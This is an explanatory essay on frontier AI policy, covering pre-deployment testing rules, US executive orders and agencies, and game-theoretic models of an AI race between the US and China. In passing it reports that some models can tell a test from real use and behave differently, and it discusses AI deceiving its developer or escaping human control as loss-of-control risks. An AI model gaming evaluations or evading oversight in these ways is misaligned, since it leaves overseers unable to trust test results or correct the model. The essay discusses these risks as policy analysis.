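# Frontier AI as a national security priority and its tensions with pre-deployment safety regulation

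## What do "national security priority" and "pre-deployment safety regulation" mean?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They are a type of foundation model, which takes large amounts of data and computing power ("compute") to produce and can be used for many applications, from writing software to analysing scientific results. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, listed OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples, and newer models have since surpassed both. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in building frontier models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot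 AI also build them.

Governments increasingly treat frontier AI models as a matter of national security, and many are also deciding whether to make developers meet safety requirements before releasing a model. The two policies can conflict, because a government that fears falling behind a rival may see safety rules as a handicap. It may instead see them as part of its defence if it fears what the models can do.

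### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, code and other data until the model's numerical parameters, called weights, have useful values. Employees then use the model inside the company. Finally, the developer releases it, either through an app or paid connection that the developer controls, or as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the developer cannot withdraw.

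The middle stage, internal deployment, is easy to overlook. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and they stress that the system is already doing real work there. It often has fewer safeguards than customers would get. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

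The dangers a rule can address depend on when it applies. A rule that applies only at release can't stop a spy from stealing the weights a month earlier, a model from misbehaving while it has access to the company's own servers, or a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Applying a rule only after release is too late for open weights. Internal systems also change continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that give a regulator an obvious moment to check.

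Legal drafting makes this harder because many rules depend on the word "deploy", whose scope varies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, found that in most cases the word could cover more than public or commercial release. Other texts, such as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, are narrower. Evaluators under the bill would look for scheming and loss of control, but Kwon and Casper point out that enforcement would begin only once a company released the system to outsiders. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

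### Five kinds of requirement

A pre-deployment requirement, in the strict sense, is a duty a developer must meet before releasing a model. Some proposals extend the duty to training and internal use. The measures under debate range from light to heavy, and not all are requirements in this sense.

The lightest is a *published safety policy*, in which the developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California and New York both require such policies by law. But developers largely set their own thresholds, and neither state has an independent way to verify compliance.

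A developer that sees something go seriously wrong must also file an *incident report* with the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most incidents will come to light after release, so reporting protects the public mainly by improving how later models are handled. Bommasani and colleagues support such reporting, arguing that even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious failure.

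Under *voluntary access*, a developer lets the government test a model before release without any legal duty to do so. The United States has favoured this arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of early access. The weakness of voluntary access, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, is that a major developer can decline.

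*Mandatory testing* closes that gap by legally requiring the developer to test the model or submit it to the government or an outside evaluator. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. But unless the law also gives someone the power to act on a bad result, the company can still release the model.

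Under *pre-release approval*, also known as licensing or preclearance, the developer may not release a model until an authority has cleared it, so a slow or undecided regulator blocks release just as a hostile one would. The idea once had industry support. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a design for such a system, quotes Senate testimony in which Altman backed licensing based on pre-deployment risk assessments. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley proposed one in their bipartisan framework, with licences conditional on testing, risk management and incident reporting.

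Much of the public argument doesn't distinguish between these five. Someone who opposes licensing may accept incident reports, and an estimate of what approval would cost is little help in estimating the cost of publishing a policy.

### The harms in view

Amodei's proposal names four risks for testers to examine: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Other lists overlap heavily with this one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered models that could pose a serious risk to security by, for example:

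- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber operations by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

Some of these are harder to test for than others. Cyber skill can be scored. In 2025 an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major hacking competition, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Loss of control is much harder to test for because some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a clean result from such a model is weaker evidence than it looks. Automated research happens inside the company, so a test timed to the release date may miss most of it.

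The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, also includes systemic risks such as mass job displacement. These risks lie mostly outside the pre-deployment debate because testing a single model before launch could reveal little about them.

### What the security label changes

Political scientists call the process by which an issue becomes a security matter "securitisation", and it takes different forms in different places. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China. It describes an American tradition of managing harms in particular applications while giving industry broad freedom to regulate itself, and a Chinese tradition that closely links security with social stability and technological self-reliance.

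In Washington, calling frontier AI a national security priority changes which agencies are involved. Ordinary product testing would naturally fall to a standards body such as NIST, but the June 2026 order gave leading roles to the National Security Agency, the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with NIST in a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service also sees an apparent shift in focus from "safety", such as whether a model's values match human ones, towards "security", such as protecting AI from outside attack. A model that deceives its own developer fits poorly into the security category.

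The label also opens up legal powers that Congress never designed for AI. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI, ranks three among the most promising:

- **The Defense Production Act**, a Korean War law for steering industry in the interest of national defence. Section 705 lets the President demand information from companies. Section 708 lets competitors make government-approved agreements with protection from antitrust suits.
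- **Export controls**, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. "Export" has a broad meaning here and can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. The bureau can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Published software, including free and open-source software, is generally exempt.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act**, which gives the President wide authority over foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency.

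These powers are attractive because the government can use them quickly, but their legal basis is uncertain when applied to domestic developers. LawAI concludes that existing law cannot support a complete licensing system. According to a May 2026 analysis in Lawfare, courts would probably reject a mandatory review system based on the emergency powers act, and the Defense Production Act probably would not provide a stable basis either. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recommend the more modest step of using section 705 to survey the leading developers every quarter, including about models they use only internally, because the government may otherwise not know how capable the most advanced models are.

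The June 2026 order calls for a classified process to decide which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, and the administration reportedly finished its framework for early access that August without publishing it. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help anyone who wanted to do the same. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it evenly to competing companies.

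### A reason for speed and a reason for control

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these and similar statements and calls the view behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, the main threat is a rival developing advanced AI first, so a safety rule that delays development by even a month gives up some security.

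The argument for control is that if a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen, it is dangerous whichever country built it, and the developer's own country is as exposed as any other. For this reason, LawAI describes wise regulation of frontier models as "a national security imperative". Abiri goes further, arguing that deregulation fails to achieve even its own goals because capabilities spread to rivals within months, and the dangers spread with them.

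Supporters and opponents of regulation suspect each other of using security as a cover. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece, accuses technology companies of using the race with China to avoid regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the reverse accusation in the Commerce Department's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Both accusations may be partly true, but whether a particular rule would make a country safer depends on how much the rule slows developers, how close the rival is, and how dangerous the model would be without it.

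Many people hold some of each view. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the split between "doomers", who wanted testing, and "accelerationists", who wanted dominance, was already breaking down by the spring of 2026, since armies and businesses will be slow to adopt systems they do not trust. An earlier draft of the June 2026 order would have given the government 90 days of early access, but the final order cut this to 30. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes the cut to a likely compromise between officials worried about cyber risk and officials worried about keeping the American edge over China.

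### American policy to the end of 2025

Concerns about both national security and safety appeared early. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and in March 2021 its *Final Report* warned that China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade. The commission recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026, strengthening export controls, and keeping a lead of at least two generations in advanced chips. It also called for better testing, arguing that commanders would not use systems they could not trust, but this recommendation covered the government's own AI, not private developers' products.

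President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, then 73 years old, to impose reporting duties on AI developers (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). Companies building the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set new criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The duty to report did not require companies to wait for permission.

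Even so, it stretched the act beyond its usual use. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and critics objected that a law about production could not justify restrictions. LawAI thought the legal objections were weak but agreed that an indefinite reporting duty in peacetime was unusual. Commerce had begun collecting reports by late January 2024, though few details were public. In September 2024 it proposed a formal rule requiring quarterly reports. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* summarises the proposal.

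President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed another that directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

In June 2025 Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, the government testing body that the Biden administration had created in 2023, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an opinion piece, Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School saw the change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness (Carvao, 2025). That is a fair description of the tone, but the work changed less. CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given included cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons but not loss of control.

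The following month, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with a statement from Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Most of the plan follows from that goal. The annotated extracts in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, include a promise to free the private sector from "bureaucratic red tape" and an instruction to find and revise federal rules that hinder AI. But the plan also calls for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and other weapons risks. Its reason concerns competition as much as safety. Because America leads, the plan argues, dangers in American models are a preview of what its adversaries will soon have.

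CAISI was to lead those evaluations in partnership with the developers. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that CAISI had no power to issue regulations. At the end of 2025, no federal law required a company to show the government a frontier model before releasing it.

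## What is the argument that safety rules would cost a country its lead, and do models of a race support it?

The competitiveness argument holds that safety requirements slow the country that adopts them, while rivals without such requirements catch up or pull ahead. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Safety requirements slow down the developers who must meet them.
2. Developers in rival countries do not bear the same requirements.
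3. As a result, the country that adopts the requirements sees its lead shrink or disappear.
4. Losing the lead does more harm than the requirements prevent.

The country should do without the requirements if all four premises hold, but the argument fails if any one of them is false, at least for the rule in question.

### What each premise needs

A requirement slows a developer only if some work has to wait for it. A company can write its safety policy while the model is still training, and testers can examine a nearly finished version while engineers prepare the launch. Testing can also save time if it catches a fault that would have forced the company to withdraw the model. But if a model needs approval before release, the launch has to wait for somebody else's decision. The claim that rules slow developers is therefore plausible for licensing but weak for incident reports, which developers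 mostly file after release.

The effect of a safety rule on a country's lead also depends on which activity the rule slows. A rule that applies only at release mainly reduces revenue and delays adoption by businesses, because the developer can still use the model internally and start building its successor. Rules that cover training or internal use could slow progress in capabilities, and a lead in capabilities is closer to what people usually fear losing when they talk about national security.

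The claim that rivals escape the rules is partly false if their own governments impose similar ones, or if the rules cover every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based. But rules on sales don't cover a system that a rival builds for its own army, so someone worried mainly about military power could accept all this and still believe that rivals escape the rules.

Whether safety rules would cost a country its lead depends on the size of the lead and on whether the delays add up. Suppose a country is six months ahead and each new model must wait 30 days for testing. If the developer builds the next model during the wait, the lead at release falls to five months and stays there. If work on the next model can't begin until the last one has passed, each generation adds another month of delay, and the lead is gone after six generations. The argument also assumes that the lead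 would last without the rules. If rivals copy each advance within months anyway, dropping the rules does little to preserve it.

The last premise is a comparison, and people often argue for only one side of it. Suppose a rule raises the chance of losing the lead by five percentage points and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one point. The rule is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. So someone can think that losing to China would be terrible and still favour a rule that barely affects who wins, or take catastrophe seriously and still oppose a rule that does little to prevent it.

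### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI asked the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He then repeated the phrase on Truth Social and added that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (post reproduced in Republic World, *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*). In the same post he claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Trump seems to object more to standing rules than to government power over the companies.

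Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been just as blunt a few days earlier, telling an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country if China pulled away in AI. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Bessent was apparently answering people who object to data centres near their homes, while Trump was answering both them and the call for a slowdown. Their remarks support the claims that losing would be disastrous and that China won't hold back, but neither man was assessing a particular testing rule or said how much a given requirement would slow American developers.

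At a House hearing on 15 September, a member of Congress suggested that it did not matter who first developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Bessent replied that it made a great difference whether good or bad people held the technology, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had developed that thought much further in a 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its first owner a military advantage large enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed opponent. An authoritarian government could also use superintelligence to watch and coerce its own population, perhaps so effectively that nobody could ever remove that government from power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,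 oppose racing but call this a reasonable fear.

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is about safety. He writes that a "healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a country that is well ahead can take some months to make its systems safe when the danger is greatest, while a country level with its rival cannot. On this view, a strict rule today wastes time that would be more valuable later.

This is a serious argument, and it changes the question from whether to spend time on safety to when. But it works only if the leader actually stops at the right moment, when it is close to winning, and uses its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt the United States would, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator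 at home. A rule that takes effect only once models reach a set level of danger would address part of this worry. It would keep the early speed and make slowing down later a requirement instead of a promise.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Economists and philosophers have tried to test this reasoning with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was an early and influential attempt.

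- Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Caution costs speed, so a team's score is *c* − *s*. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
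- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, *µ*, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is small, a team can gain far more by skipping precautions than by being skilled.

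In an example with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, two teams start at a safety level of 0.8 and neither knows either team's capability, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But its AI is also slightly more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces the gain by 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The team still comes out ahead, so each team has an incentive to cut safety.

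Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed at complete safety, but its chance of winning safely has fallen from 50% to 25%.

In general, when nobody knows any capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of *µ* divided by *e* times the number of teams, or 1 if that figure is higher. Armstrong and colleagues derive other formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Together they give these chances of disaster:

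| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more to the technology's development. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

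One result supports Aschenbrenner. In this model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, a larger lead makes the leading team choose more safety. Its safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by enmity (*e*). At *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, while a leader ahead by a full point chooses complete safety.

If a rule holds both teams to complete safety, each keeps its even chance of winning and the risk of disaster disappears, so a common rule helps everybody. The competitiveness argument is about a rule that binds only one side. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out that case, but their model can be applied to it. If one team in the first example is held to complete safety while the other stays at a safety level of 0.5, the regulated team wins only one race in eight, as opponents of regulation fear.

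But the other team would not want to stay at 0.5. Its opponent is now slower, so it can be more cautious, and its best choice rises to about 0.82. The regulated team then wins a third of the time, always safely. The unregulated team wins safely about 54% of the time, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The regulated team does lose the lead, in the sense that it now usually finishes second, but its chance of winning safely rises from 25% to 33%.

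That result depends on the rival knowing about the rule, believing in it and responding by slowing down. It also depends on how the regulated side feels about defeat. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Extending the same calculation to a team that clearly feels that way reverses the result, so that its own safety rule leaves it worse off. Such a preference is not absurd. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and prefer a double-digit risk of losing control to the prospect of lagging behind.

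The model also assumes the first premise, that safety rules slow development, so it can't be used to test it. It treats safety only as something that reduces speed, and leaves out precautions that make a product work better or that customers will pay for. It can still show what follows if the premise is true.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Without enforcement, neither side has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because the other would always gain by breaking it.

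In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to cooperate if the other will, and international relations scholars also call this a trust dilemma. If an AI race works this way, both sides holding back is a stable outcome, and so is both sides racing. Each side will hold back only if it is confident that the other will too, so being able to check what the other is doing matters more than punishment.

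*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the first game with a nuclear build-up. Building weapons costs each side 1, and a side that builds alone takes 2 from the other. For the second game, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give payoffs for a race to superintelligence. A player's results look like this:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
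|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (nuclear build-up) | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Stag hunt (superintelligence) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two games differ in the payoff for racing alone, which is better than the payoff for mutual restraint in the nuclear example but much worse in the superintelligence example.

The LessWrong essay derives the dividing line from the chance that a newly built superintelligence destroys everyone, the value of winning (*W*) and the badness of doom (*D*). If the rival holds back, racing is worthwhile only when the chance of success times *W* exceeds the chance of doom times *D*. The game therefore becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

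The formula for the dividing line leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because the line depends on what a country should do when its rival is *not* building. In this model, Bessent's remark that "there is no day after tomorrow" therefore doesn't describe an obstacle to mutual restraint. His remark that "China won't pause" does, because the best reply in a stag hunt to a rival who will race regardless is to race.

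One commenter on the essay objected that leaders may not weigh the outcomes this way. A leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value a quick win as highly as avoiding doom, which would move the threshold to 50%.

Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, but by a different argument. They accept, for the sake of argument, what advocates of racing believe about superintelligence, which is that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that three dangers follow from the same assumptions. Losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be fatal to the country that built it. Rivals who expected such a system would have reason to attack before it was finished. And the few people in control of it could overpower the courts and legislature at home,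 so even a successful American project might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

They also give an example in which a rational state would race anyway. In it, American officials believe there is a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control. They also believe there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad. Building looks less risky, so they build. If inspections could convince Washington that the chance of China building one was below 10%, restraint would become the safer choice.

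This is a good argument against an all-out dash for superintelligence. It is weaker against ordinary competition, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish such a dash from the more common American aim of a general technological advantage. Someone could accept everything in *The Manhattan Trap* and still think that a particular testing rule for this year's models is too burdensome.

### One model with four outcomes

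*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model that includes both games as special cases. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues wrote the paper to answer the objection that a moratorium would, in the words of the American Enterprise Institute, "hand an enormous advantage to China". Most of them are at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

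Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state runs no such risk but loses speed. It can still win, though, so a "pause" in the equations resembles a very strict safety rule more than a halt to development. Four parameters decide what the states do:

- **The capability gap** is how far the frontrunner is ahead.
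- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and a safe defeat is worth nothing.
- **The cost of losing control** is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty** reflects doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. The greater it is, the less a capability gap settles who wins.

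The first of four possible outcomes is *Preemption*, in which both states race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. In *Trust*, the stag hunt, each will pause if it believes the other will. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.

Their equations imply that equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with uncertainty set at 0.1, both race if they think losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in the Trust outcome, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold drops to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the first threshold by a similar amount and the second to about 2.2, because neither side can count on winning even if it sprints.

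Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, again with a winner who takes all and uncertainty at 0.1. It would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard does not, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This is the outcome that proponents of the competitiveness argument fear most, and it can happen in the model. The frontrunner pauses because joining the race would add too much to the risk of catastrophe. With a lead of 0.5, the laggard's chance would be only about 3% even while the frontrunner paused.

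In The New Indian Express, the policy scholar Aditya Sinha applied the model to the politics of September 2026. Trump and Bessent had in effect set the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and to tighten chip controls on China, a combination Sinha read as planning for Subversion. Sinha argued that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. The equations only partly support this. A wider gap makes the laggard harder to persuade, because the laggard has less to lose by gambling, but also makes the gamble less likely to succeed, which may be all that supporters of chip controls want.

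The model's result depends heavily on how bad losing control would be, which nobody can measure. The 15% figure is the paper's own estimate, drawn from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to very bad outcomes. The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, but its evidence is mostly open letters, polls and institutions from 2023 and 2024, and Washington has since rescinded or renamed some of those institutions' work. *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), a shorter account by the same group, accepts that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

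For a government choosing a testing rule, the model's larger gap is that states can only race or pause completely. The authors suggest adding an option to continue with more safety. Lighter rules wouldn't automatically do better, though. If racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, equally matched states would need to think losing control about 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, up from 1.6, before they would choose to avoid the remaining risk. In the model's equations, a racer gains the most speed for the added risk when it drops its first precautions.

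The game is also played only once, whereas real governments can watch and respond to each other for years. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) models the contest as a series of interactions between the United States and China, which is closer to how a testing regime would operate.

Some doubt that a higher risk of catastrophe will lead states to stop. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's victory more. Roussel and colleagues would call this Preemption, and their mathematics does not rule it out. The two accounts differ over how governments rank the outcomes. If leaders think coming second is about as bad as extinction, the prisoner's dilemma describes the race correctly, and only rules that bind both sides can help.

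### The security dilemma and race rhetoric

A rival's intentions depend partly on what the leader does, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so that the other responds in kind and both end up more exposed. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict. The problem is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

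AI may have both features. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced systems could help an attacker design biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that nuclear deterrence relies on. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side must guess how strong the other is. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat most such attacks, even by a superintelligence. But even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

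Katzke and Futerman argue against the idea that the United States could have a comfortable lead. They see only three ways for an American superintelligence project to avoid provoking an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is hard when the work needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be close and the United States would have no spare months for safety. The lead also won't last if spies can steal the work, and if they can't, China will be more tempted to use force.

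Preventive war between nuclear powers still seems unlikely, and Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt it will happen, including that politicians may keep dismissing superintelligence as science fiction. The milder form of the dilemma is already visible. After American officials spoke of dominance, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". NDTV Profit reported that Gao gave this as the reason for China's own commitment to leading in AI.

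If talk of a race can help cause one, the people who talk that way bear some responsibility for it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that such rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, whether or not a race was under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, writing that the story of China racing towards superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

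Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is racing to build superintelligence. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed its survival depended on winning. Much of the lobbying also comes from technology companies.

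On the other side, the American Enterprise Institute points to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a company's ambition rather than a government programme, but a foreign intelligence service may struggle to tell the two apart. A secretive government's public silence is also weak evidence of what it is doing. And even if China isn't pursuing superintelligence, the competitiveness argument holds as long as capable Chinese developers keep improving while American ones wait for approval. Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique therefore weakens the claim that losing would be the end of everything more than it weakens the worry about ordinary commercial and military competition.

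### Accepting the race and rejecting the conclusion

Unlike the critics of race rhetoric, Abiri grants in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries are competing. He argues against deregulation on grounds that correspond closely to the premises of the competitiveness argument.

Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe in the short, medium and long term, first by exposing people to cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then by helping small groups make biological weapons, and eventually by leading governments to deploy systems they can't control. The argument's weakness is that domestic rules govern only domestic developers, so an American testing requirement would not stop a terrorist from downloading a foreign open-weight model. The requirement could still do a great deal of good while American models remain the most capable, and therefore the most dangerous.

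Abiri says that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, and also draws on experience with environmental law. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could prompt cleaner inventions. This is evidence that regulation does not always cripple an industry, but it applies imperfectly to frontier AI. Carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, and a delay too small to notice in that industry could matter a lot to AI developers, who measure their lead in months.

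Abiri objects that capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last, noting that performance gaps between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country can also lose its lead when competitors copy its models. On the day of Bessent's speech, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American frontier models, according to The Straits Times. To the extent that the follower depends on copying the leader, a rule that slows the leader also slows the follower.

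A defender of the competitiveness argument can reply that if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, a country three months ahead at that moment might never be caught. Katzke and Futerman accept that a decisive advantage probably requires such a leap, since other countries would keep up if progress were gradual. But they also expect AI to be hardest to control during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and researchers will have little time to invent new ones. Skipping safety work would therefore be most dangerous in the same case where a small lead matters most.

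## How far ahead is the United States, and what does the lead consist of?

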